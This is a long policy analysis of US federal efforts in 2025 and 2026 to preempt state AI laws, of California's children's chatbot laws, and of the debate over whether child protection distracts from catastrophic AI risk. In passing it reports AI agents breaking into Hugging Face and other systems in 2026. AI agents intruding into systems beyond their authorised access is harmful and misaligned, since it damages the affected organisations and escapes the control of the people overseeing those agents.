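State legislators had mostly regulated children's chatbots and frontier models in separate laws, so federal officials could try to override one kind and leave the other alone. After a first attempt to block nearly all state AI laws failed in 2025, the main federal proposals exempted child protection in some form. Under those proposals, a state rule that counted as child protection would probably survive, while a rule about catastrophic risk might not. The distinction between the two senses of "AI safety" had been mostly a matter of vocabulary, but it would now determine which state laws stayed in force.

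### The 2025 moratorium

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws by attaching a ten-year ban to the 2025 budget bill. Common Sense Media campaigned against it, arguing mainly that states would lose the power to protect kids and teens. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and longtime advocate of online safety laws, then negotiated a shorter, narrower version. She withdrew her support on the Senate floor a day later, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

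The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Top Republicans in Congress wanted to block state AI rules before the vote and kept trying afterwards, so presumably many of the 99 senators were giving up on a ban they expected to fail. The child-safety groups' influence is also hard to judge. They had made the ban look like a threat to children, and the senator who ended the compromise was their ally on child safety, but Zweifel-Keegan attributes the ban's failure to quarrels among Republicans.

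### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal state laws, so this one puts pressure on states indirectly. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gives the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court (Section 3). The Commerce Department has 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws (Section 4), and states that have them lose access to part of a federal broadband program (Section 5). Commerce's list must include laws that may force AI companies to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. That requirement could particularly threaten frontier laws, which consist largely of duties to disclose and report.

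The exemption for children is in Section 8, which requires two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal policy. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety protections, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. This limits only what the advisers may recommend. Sections 3 to 5 don't mention children, so on the text alone the task force could sue over a chatbot law such as California's SB 243. The order doesn't define "child safety protections".

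PACT's *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States* called the order a gift to Big Tech that would leave AI almost wholly unregulated, and Futurism claimed that it endangered state child-safety rules. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* urged Congress to distinguish child safety and transparency laws from "Colorado-style ideological mandates", meaning rules against algorithmic discrimination. The think tank praised Utah and Arkansas for laws of the first kind. Its support for state transparency laws was unusual, since later federal proposals treated frontier transparency as the main area of regulation to take away from states.

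The administration's best-known target was Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission's two members agreed to invite comments on a draft statement that federal law would impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. The administration thus concentrated its legal attack on discrimination rules, but in February it had also opposed a bill that included child protection, writing to Utah's Senate majority leader against HB 286, which combined child-protection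 and frontier AI rules.

### The White House framework

The White House released its recommendation to Congress on March 20, 2026, as a four-page document with no legal force. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes its main demand, that Congress "should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the framework would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, which the White House calls inherently interstate. States also couldn't penalize developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models. A law based on the framework would clearly preempt SB 53, California's frontier law, which regulates how companies manage the risks of models they are developing.

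Lawyers summarized the exemption for children in two ways. In WilmerHale's summary, Congress should spare "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Generally applicable laws cover everyone, whatever technology they use. SB 243 covers only companion chatbots, so that exemption would not protect it. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* gives the same reading. But Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists child safety laws separately from laws of general applicability, which would protect SB 243 as well. On the narrower reading, Congress could override most of the new state chatbot laws while claiming to leave child protection alone.

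The framework would have replaced them with federal rules. It asked Congress for age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also warned against vague content standards and "open-ended liability", a phrase that could easily describe a duty of care. Blackburn's own bill, the Trump America AI Act, would leave more room for state laws. According to Steptoe, it would override a state child-safety law only where that law directly conflicted with the federal standard.

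### The June 2026 offer

One of two efforts under way in Congress by June was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and required large frontier developers to write and carry out risk plans and report critical incidents to a federal center. The draft, also covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), left states free to regulate how people use AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, promised to preserve "the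 ability of states and parents to protect children".

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Opponents doubted that the draft's boundary between development and use would hold. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court against state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their worry is reasonable. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a child can force a company to retrain the model behind it, so a court could treat it as a rule about either use or development.

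Meanwhile, the White House was offering senators an explicit trade, Stan (2026) reported on June 10 in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn led the work on the text, and her office said there would be no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety".

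That week, White House officials met conservative advocacy groups, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, as well as a nonpartisan organization against sexual violence. They met separately with companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan describes the officials as eager for a package that could pass both chambers, though they wouldn't comment on any bills that might go into it.

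Congress had enacted neither half of the trade by December. Even without a refusal by child-safety groups, the obstacles Zweifel-Keegan listed in June were substantial. The two chambers were already split over a duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, warned that many senators worried about infringing on states' rights, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saw little time for a deal in the calendar. Blackburn had a reason to want a deal that year, because she was running for governor of Tennessee and hoping for Trump's endorsement.

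### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The bill narrowed the override. Section 9(b) of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. Unlike the bar in the June draft, this one has no expiry date.

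The sponsors meant the clause to cover laws already in force, although the word "new" might suggest otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of statute that the clause targets.

Section 9(c) contains four savings clauses, which let states keep generally applicable laws, rules on how deployers and users apply AI, rules on the state's own use of it, and laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm by AI systems. The last clause's examples include self-harm content, sexual content, age verification and parental controls. The White House framework left open whether a child protection law aimed only at chatbots would be exempt, but under this wording it clearly would be.

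The clause for minors may not do much, because section 9(b) reaches mainly catastrophic risk and SB 243 would probably have survived without the clause. It matters more for incident reporting, which the bill defines to cover safety incidents "involving an AI model". The definition's examples include the material failure of a safety mitigation, with no minimum harm. If a state made developers report each time a chatbot's safeguards failed with a suicidal user, a company could argue that federal law displaced the duty. The state could invoke the clause for minors if the user was 15 but not if he was 40. The clause for rules on use would help with the 40-year-old only if the state's rule imposed nothing on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. The exemption for minors has no such condition. Under this bill, protecting children would therefore give states the safest basis for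 regulating what developers do before release. Vulnerable adults, who also belong to the user-protection sense of AI safety, would get less protection.

The bill's own duties go well beyond those in the state frontier laws. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Under SB 53, a company is judged only on whether it has followed its own framework. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with cyberweapons, which fills a gap in SB 53. Someone who cared only about catastrophe could sensibly prefer this bill to all three state laws.

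Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the protections would arrive late, because state laws would lose their force immediately while the federal market for safety assessments would take years to develop. The text supports this, since the largest developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the government licensed the first one with capacity for the work. ARI also criticized the lack of a channel for whistleblowers and warned that drafting problems could make the override broader than its sponsors intended.

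On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that changes the override to "floor preemption". The federal law would set a minimum, so state laws that protect people more would stand and weaker ones would give way. Frontier laws would no longer need to pass as child protection to survive, but they would have to be stricter than the federal law. That can be hard to judge. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million per violation, whereas the July bill capped fines at $1 million for each day a violation continues. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective, and the outline was released without a full text that might settle the question.

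California's two 2025 laws show how the proposals differ. The entries are based on a reading of the wording alone, since no court has interpreted any of these texts.

| Proposal | SB 243, on companion chatbots | SB 53, on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation ordered in December 2025 | Spared where it protects children | Exposed |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Spared on Steptoe's reading, exposed on WilmerHale's | Overridden |
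| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably spared as a rule on use | Possibly overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Almost certainly spared | Overridden on disclosure and incident reports |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Presumably spared | Stands only where it is stricter than federal law |

### The case for a single national standard

Supporters of preemption have substantive arguments. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Frazier, who testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025, based a constitutional argument on the founders' decision to replace the Articles of Confederation with a stronger union. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* presents a single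 standard as important to economic competition with China.

At a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, argued for federal preemption on practical grounds. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. He said small firms might leave some states altogether. CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also counts the benefits of overriding state AI laws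 generally, so a bill that spared most of them would presumably save much less.

The carve-outs don't fit the patchwork argument well. Schruers' example comes from online safety rules, and states have introduced dozens of chatbot bills with different definitions and duties, while the three frontier laws already share most of their definitions. If the aim were to spare companies from conflicting rules, Congress would have more reason to unify the chatbot laws than the frontier ones. The carve-outs mostly do the reverse, which suggests that the drafters were thinking about votes as well as compliance costs.

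There is a separate argument for national rules on catastrophic risk. A state can't contain a pandemic or a cyberattack that starts elsewhere, and federal agencies have intelligence and technical staff that states lack. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, opposes broad preemption and objected that three years without state rules is "a lifetime in AI". But even he told the December panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He supports this division once Congress has acted. Until then, a bar on state frontier laws may leave no one responsible for catastrophic risk.

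### Carve-outs and coalitions

In 2025 a parents' group and a group worried about bioweapons both wanted to defeat the moratorium, because it threatened laws that each wanted. Once a proposal exempts children's laws, the parents' group has less reason to fight. If it drops out, the remaining opponents may also lose their most popular objection. Common Sense Media's 2025 poll had found more opposition to federal limits on state laws when the question mentioned lost protections for kids. Without that objection, defenders of SB 53 would have to win support for a law meant to protect hypothetical victims. The June offer also gave child-safety groups a chance at a federal law they had wanted for years.

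If the groups refuse to settle separately, sponsors have to defeat all of them at once. Each has its own reasons to refuse. Child-safety advocates may distrust the wording of an exemption or expect courts to read it narrowly. They may also want states to be free to address harms nobody has foreseen. People worried about catastrophe also have an incentive to settle, because the FRONTIER Act offers them strong federal oversight in exchange for giving up the state laws.

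The evidence gives some support to both accounts. Blackburn accepted a narrower moratorium in 2025, which shows that concessions can win over a champion of child safety, but she abandoned it within a day. PACT rejected the executive order despite its exemption, though it gave up little by doing so because the exemption covered only a future recommendation. Conservative family groups went to the White House in June 2026, which shows only that the administration thought they might be willing to make a deal.

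Frontier rules still had defenders after the carve-outs. ARI kept objecting to the override after the bill had exempted laws for minors, though its president credited the sponsors with fixing some of the problems that public interest groups had raised in June. State legislators fought for their right to write both kinds of law. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), opponents of the June draft included the Tech Oversight Project, which complained that the draft traded away child safety laws, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who rejected preemption outright. This evidence suggests that a coalition survived, with considerable help from conservatives who care about states' rights. Neither chamber held a floor vote on the carve-outs, so nobody knows how many members they would have won over.

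### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November. The revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The July version had not left committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

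A federal floor, which states could exceed, is closer to what EPIC and other critics of preemption want. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Industry would gain less from a floor, because companies would still face different rules wherever a state chose to be stricter. Democrats can set the terms in committee, but their 56 senators fall short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Any federal law on state AI rules will therefore probably need Republican votes, and the exemption for children is one of the few provisions that have appeared in both parties' proposals.

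Until Congress acts, state laws of both kinds remain in force. New York's and Illinois' frontier laws and New York's second chatbot law are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The executive order and its task force also remain in place, and the task force has no instruction to spare laws that protect children. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

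## The argument that child protection is a distraction

The June 2026 offer treated child protection as something to trade for the override of other state AI laws. Some people who worry about catastrophe have a broader complaint, that effort spent on chatbots and teenagers is effort lost to a much larger danger. They usually make only part of the case at a time, but the parts add up to three premises and a conclusion:

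1. The public's attention and legislators' time are limited, so whatever goes to chatbots is lost to catastrophic risk.
2. Rules on children's chatbots do little to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Narrow laws use up the demand for regulation. Once a legislature has passed one, voters and legislators feel that they have dealt with AI.
4. People whose priority is preventing catastrophe should therefore not spend effort on child protection.

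Few people accept the whole argument. A commenter under *lc's shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, gave an example of the first premise after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The commenter wrote that the French press had mostly overlooked the event, despite campaigners' efforts, because the country's ban on social media for under-15s had overshadowed it. This is one campaigner's impression, and the competing story was about social media rather than chatbots. But it is the kind of competition the premise describes, in which child protection and loss of control are both in the news and editors prefer the child-protection story.

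The second premise is the least disputed, at least for the laws passed in 2025. Nothing in California's SB 243 would slow down an AI agent attacking a hospital or a person building a weapon. People can accept this premise and still think SB 243 is a good law, because preventing catastrophes was not its purpose.

The same LessWrong commenter came close to stating the third premise. On this view, an alarming incident helps to reduce existential risk only if somebody has already explained that risk to the public. Otherwise governments will respond to the nearest familiar problem, which in the Hugging Face incident was cybersecurity, and miss the chance to regulate loss of control. The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a related point about children when he warns against narrow solutions (Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*).

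The first two premises are about the time that chatbot rules take from other work. The third is that a success for child protection makes a later success against catastrophe less likely, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to want chatbot laws to fail, or at least to come later. Someone who rejects it could still decide to work only on frontier AI, because child-safety groups will campaign for chatbot laws anyway and one more volunteer may add little.

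### Whether child-safety activism does harm

A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on limited attention. It came up in a discussion among people worried about catastrophic risk in the summer of 2025, soon after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. One participant suggested that people with that worry consider jobs at the organizations that had fought the ban, both to do useful work and to gain experience and connections. The participant's list included two child-safety groups, Fairplay and Common Sense Media, and policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation.

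Another participant thought most of the list looked promising but objected to the child-safety groups. This person believed that the great majority of child-safety activism does a lot of harm, and that it helped against the ban only by luck. If that is right, a campaigner who joins such a group would be doing harm even if the group drew no public attention away from other issues. The objection also applies to looser alliances, since allies lend each other credibility.

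The objector didn't say which harms they meant. Critics of online child-safety laws usually say that age checks make everyone identify themselves and that broad bans cut teenagers off from useful information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, objects that the GUARD Act could put age checks on search engines that use AI. These are real harms, but they vary a great deal from bill to bill, and a crisis protocol like the one in SB 243 causes almost none of them. The objector's phrase "the great majority" covers a whole movement, so supporting it would take something like a survey of what child-safety groups have won, which nobody in the discussion offered.

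A third participant looked into Fairplay's aims and partly agreed. Stopping schools from contacting children on social media, or keeping Google's Gemini away from children under 13, had nothing to do with the dangers this person cared about. But the participant argued that child-safety activists are among the only groups with a record of winning limits on AI that companies actually enforce. The participant pointed to image generation, where a company's models often block far more than they do when writing text, and where Gemini 2.5 came with stricter default settings. The participant thought this wouldn't have happened without child-safety campaigns.

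The reply has some support. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched developers' technical documentation and found that child abuse material and sexual content were among the subjects developers had considered from early on. But activists weren't the only cause. Possessing or distributing child abuse images was a serious crime long before models could generate them, so companies had to worry about prosecutors as well as campaigners. The limits in question are mostly filters and settings that control what a product will show, whereas people worried about catastrophe also want limits on what companies build.

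Even so, the catastrophic-risk camp's own record in law compares poorly with that of child protection. By the end of 2025, the camp had won SB 53, which lets companies write their own rules, while companies already had no choice about making their image generators refuse requests for sexual pictures of children.

### Whether attention works like a budget

The first premise is plausible because newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. People worried about extinction have often had to argue against it themselves, since critics have long accused them of distracting the public from the present harms of AI, such as biased software and deepfakes. They usually reply that if limited attention were enough to make one cause a distraction from another, campaigners for better hospitals would be distracting people from climate change, which hardly anyone claims. Attention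 to one subject may even increase interest in a related one. For example, someone who reads about drunk driving is probably more receptive to a story about dangerous roads.

One explanation for why people make the complaint so often about AI is that they are competing for status. If a government acts on extinction risk, it implicitly admits that the people who spent years warning about it were right. Those people gain credibility on every other subject too, and their opponents lose some. On this account, people say "X distracts from Y" when the advocates of X and Y are rivals, and rarely when the same people care about both.

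The status theory fits some of the evidence. The objection to Fairplay and Common Sense Media was about what kind of activists they are, and it came from someone who was happy with the other groups on the list, which had fought the same ban. But the theory is a guess about motives, and there is a simpler explanation for some of the people it describes. Critics who think extinction from AI is a fantasy are saying what they believe when they call it a distraction from a real problem.

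Almost nobody in the catastrophic-risk camp thinks the harm to children is imaginary. When its members call child protection a distraction, they must mean either that it matters less than preventing catastrophe or that they dislike the allies it would bring them. The first claim can be reasonable, because even a fairly unlikely danger to everyone alive can outweigh a danger to some teenagers. But it doesn't follow that the public has to stop caring about one to care about the other.

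Attention is probably scarcer in the short term than in the long term. Newspapers assign reporters to beats, so a technology reporter who spends a week on a chatbot lawsuit isn't covering loss of control that week. This makes the French example plausible, since it concerns a single news cycle. Over a longer period, editors can move reporters onto a subject that has become important. AI's rapid rise in Blue Rose Research's polling suggests that total attention isn't fixed. In 2026, coverage of chatbots and coverage of dangerous models seem to have grown together.

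Legislators' time is harder to expand. In June 2026, Chuck Schumer doubted that the Senate had time for a deal on children's safety and state AI laws. But objections from Rand Paul and Ted Cruz, not a shortage of time, stopped the frontier bills in September.

### The experiment on existential-risk stories

The best-known direct test of a distraction claim is an article by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. They tested the complaint that warnings about catastrophic risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, which they called the distraction hypothesis. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Each group read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described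 its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, which is consistent with polls that put extinction near the bottom of the public's worries about AI.

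This is fairly strong evidence against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about individual people. The sample is large, and because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, the differences between the groups can't come from who chooses to read about extinction. But the experiment shows only that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. The argument against child protection depends on the reverse effect, and the experiment doesn't show whether reading about a teenager's suicide makes people worry less about catastrophe.

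The result might well apply to child protection too, since it suggests that worry about one danger doesn't displace worry about another. But participants were already very worried about present harms, and a strong worry may be harder to displace than a weak one. Concern about extinction is weaker, so a vivid story about a child could conceivably displace it even though the reverse doesn't happen.

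The experiment is also limited as evidence either for or against the first premise, because it measured concern, and people can be very concerned about many things at once. The premise is about what people do when they have to choose, for instance which bill they call their senator about. A better test would show one group a story about a chatbot and a suicide and another group an unrelated story, then ask both to rank several AI policies by importance. If the first group ranked rules for frontier models lower than the second did, the premise would have some support.

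*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the finding weighs against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals, but says the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true. Voters might go on worrying about all of AI's risks while a foundation moves its grants or a government gives a small team of experts a new subject to work on, and an experiment with headlines would not detect those changes.

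### The charge that extinction talk serves industry

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, made the opposite accusation in April 2026. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies draw attention away from the harms their products already cause by talking about dangers that might arrive one day, such as the end of civilization. He compares them with the tobacco industry, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied that tactic, but he considers the AI companies' approach new.

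Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the sequence of events in 2023. In March, some executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and had been discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, which he says threatened the companies' profits. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Earlier official documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, hadn't mentioned the collapse of society.

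The sequence shows that policymakers' language changed, but not why. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the distraction argument into steps. For each harmful effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, it considers whether the talk caused the effect and whether the effect would distract anyone from present harms. For example, critics claim that the talk drives hype and investment. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the speed of investment then caused the worry. The same explanation would cover von der Leyen's speech, which she gave less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

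The paper also gives reasons to doubt that companies use talk of extinction to hide present harms. It notes that their recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, because these can damage their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements restricted discussion of all kinds of harm. Kayser-Bril himself raises the possibility of a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, but thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how powerful the story was and went along with it.

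Another difficulty is what legislators did when they took the story seriously. The final AI Act kept its rules on discriminatory systems and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. In California, SB 53 became the first state law on catastrophic AI risk, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying made it weaker than it might have been. Companies that wanted the public to think about catastrophe instead of present harms would have little reason to weaken a law about catastrophe. The two are compatible if companies like talk of catastrophe but oppose laws about it, and Kayser-Bril does say that von der Leyen's praise was for voluntary rules.

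People in the catastrophic-risk camp sometimes make the same accusation in reverse. They suspect that a clever public relations firm would steer critics of AI away from extinction and toward complaints that are easy to refute, such as exaggerated claims about water use. They infer this from what would benefit the companies and have no evidence that any firm has done it. There is little evidence of a secret strategy in either case. California provides better evidence of what a company does when several AI laws are proposed, because one company there wrote a child-protection measure.

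### AB 1064 and the veto

In its 2025 session, the California legislature considered two bills on children and chatbots, SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 had the support of Common Sense Media and originally required safety audits, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. Audits would have gone well beyond crisis protocols for children, because they would have let outsiders inspect how a company tests its product.

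Legislators removed the audits before the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom. The remaining text banned offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably do things like encourage self-harm or talk about sex. Lobbyists for OpenAI and the large tech trade groups still opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all.

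Newsom signed SB 243 the same month. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said industry pressure had heavily watered down the law and called it "basically a Nothing Burger." OpenAI praised Newsom for signing it.

These events support a limited version of the third premise. Newsom could veto the stronger bill and still say he had protected children, because he had a weaker one to sign. But both bills were about child protection. He had signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, two weeks earlier, so SB 243 can't have satisfied the demand for it.

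### The rival ballot measures

After the veto, in the fall of 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure called the California Kids AI Safety Act, with provisions similar to those in the vetoed bill. California lets citizens put laws directly to the voters if they collect enough signatures. In December, OpenAI proposed its own measure, which largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, whichever received more votes would win, so a voter who supported both might have helped defeat the stronger one. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative* (2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative and said it was designed to block stronger protections.

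Here a company used the third premise as a deliberate tactic. It took an existing narrow law and offered it to voters as a complete solution. This worries people concerned about catastrophe because the tactic isn't specific to child protection, and a company could do the same with a weak law on frontier AI.

On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which went further than OpenAI's draft. Companies would have to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18. They would also have to stop their chatbots from simulating romance with children or claiming to be sentient, and undergo independent audits for child-safety risks, with the results going to the state attorney general. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using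 chatbots capable of sexual conversation. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, agreed to the audits that legislators had removed from that bill.

Both sides explained their reasons to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate." Steyer pointed to polls showing overwhelming support for protecting children and said he would use whatever strategy got the rules passed. KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* that neither mentioned the lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove four people to suicide.

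The measure needed 546,651 signatures to reach the November ballot, and it would have amended the state constitution. Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 243, welcomed the merger but warned that a constitutional amendment would be very hard to update later. A rule about technology that legislators can't easily change is an extreme case of a narrow law getting in the way of a better one.

In March, a coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations wrote to OpenAI and asked it to withdraw the measure. According to EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, the protections were too narrow and the measure would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, and the company had disclosed that more than a million people discussed suicide with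 ChatGPT every week. The coalition argued that a company with this history should not help draft the law.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, OpenAI and Common Sense Media abandoned the ballot measure, and two new bills, Padilla's SB 1119 and Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks's AB 2023, built on its framework. Critics who had objected to using the ballot as much as to the measure's content got the ordinary legislative process they wanted.

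### What happened to the demand for regulation

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, passed the state senate 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, *SB 1119*, 2026), and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Operators must assess the risks to children every year and undergo outside audits. The audit reports stay confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on them. The law also lets a child or parent sue (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), which addresses the coalition's complaint about lawsuits.

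Eleven months after SB 243, California had a considerably stronger law on the same subject, with the audits that AB 1064 had lost. The senate's unanimous vote for the second law is hard to explain if the first had satisfied the public or the legislature. Steyer's contempt for SB 243 probably helped. People don't feel that a problem is solved when the law's supposed beneficiaries call it worthless, and Common Sense Media went back to campaigning almost immediately.

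The distraction argument depends more on whether the demand for rules on catastrophe survived. Newsom announced laws on independent evaluators and auditors of AI the day before he signed SB 1119. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two years earlier, he had vetoed a tougher safety bill. On September 30, the last day for signing bills, he approved a law that stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The governor's office said the day's signings strengthened the state's whole AI framework (Governor of California (2026), *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*).

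Protecting children does not appear to have exhausted California's interest in regulating AI. In both years, the state passed rules on chatbots and rules on advanced AI within weeks of each other, and the chatbot rules did not visibly get in the way of the others. But California is only one state, with an unusually long legislative session and a Democratic majority that is friendly to regulation. A legislature that meets for only a few months might have to choose between them.

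The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public in July and August, and Dario Amodei called for slower AI development six days before Newsom's order. Those events are more likely to have caused the order than anything that happened with chatbots. Newsom might have signed something stronger than an order to his own agencies if legislators had spent the spring on frontier models instead of SB 1119, but the 39 senators who voted for the bill gave no sign that they thought they were choosing between the two.

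## The argument for campaigning on child protection

Some people who worry about catastrophe want campaigners to spend more time on children, not less. They think the movement has led with extinction, the danger its own members care about most, and that the public has not responded. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Warnings about extinction move few people to act.
2. Harm to children moves many.
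3. People who join because of one concern will support action on the other.
4. Campaigners against catastrophic risk should therefore lead with children, or join groups that already do.

"Acting" here means doing something a politician notices, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or changing a vote. Supporters of the argument want people to act as well as agree because they doubt that quiet agreement changes policy. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what the public wanted on nearly 1,800 American policy questions with what the government did. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect, while those of organized interests and wealthy people had much more. Supporters reply that this finding describes issues that draw no public outcry, and that lobbyists' money has less influence once an issue decides elections.

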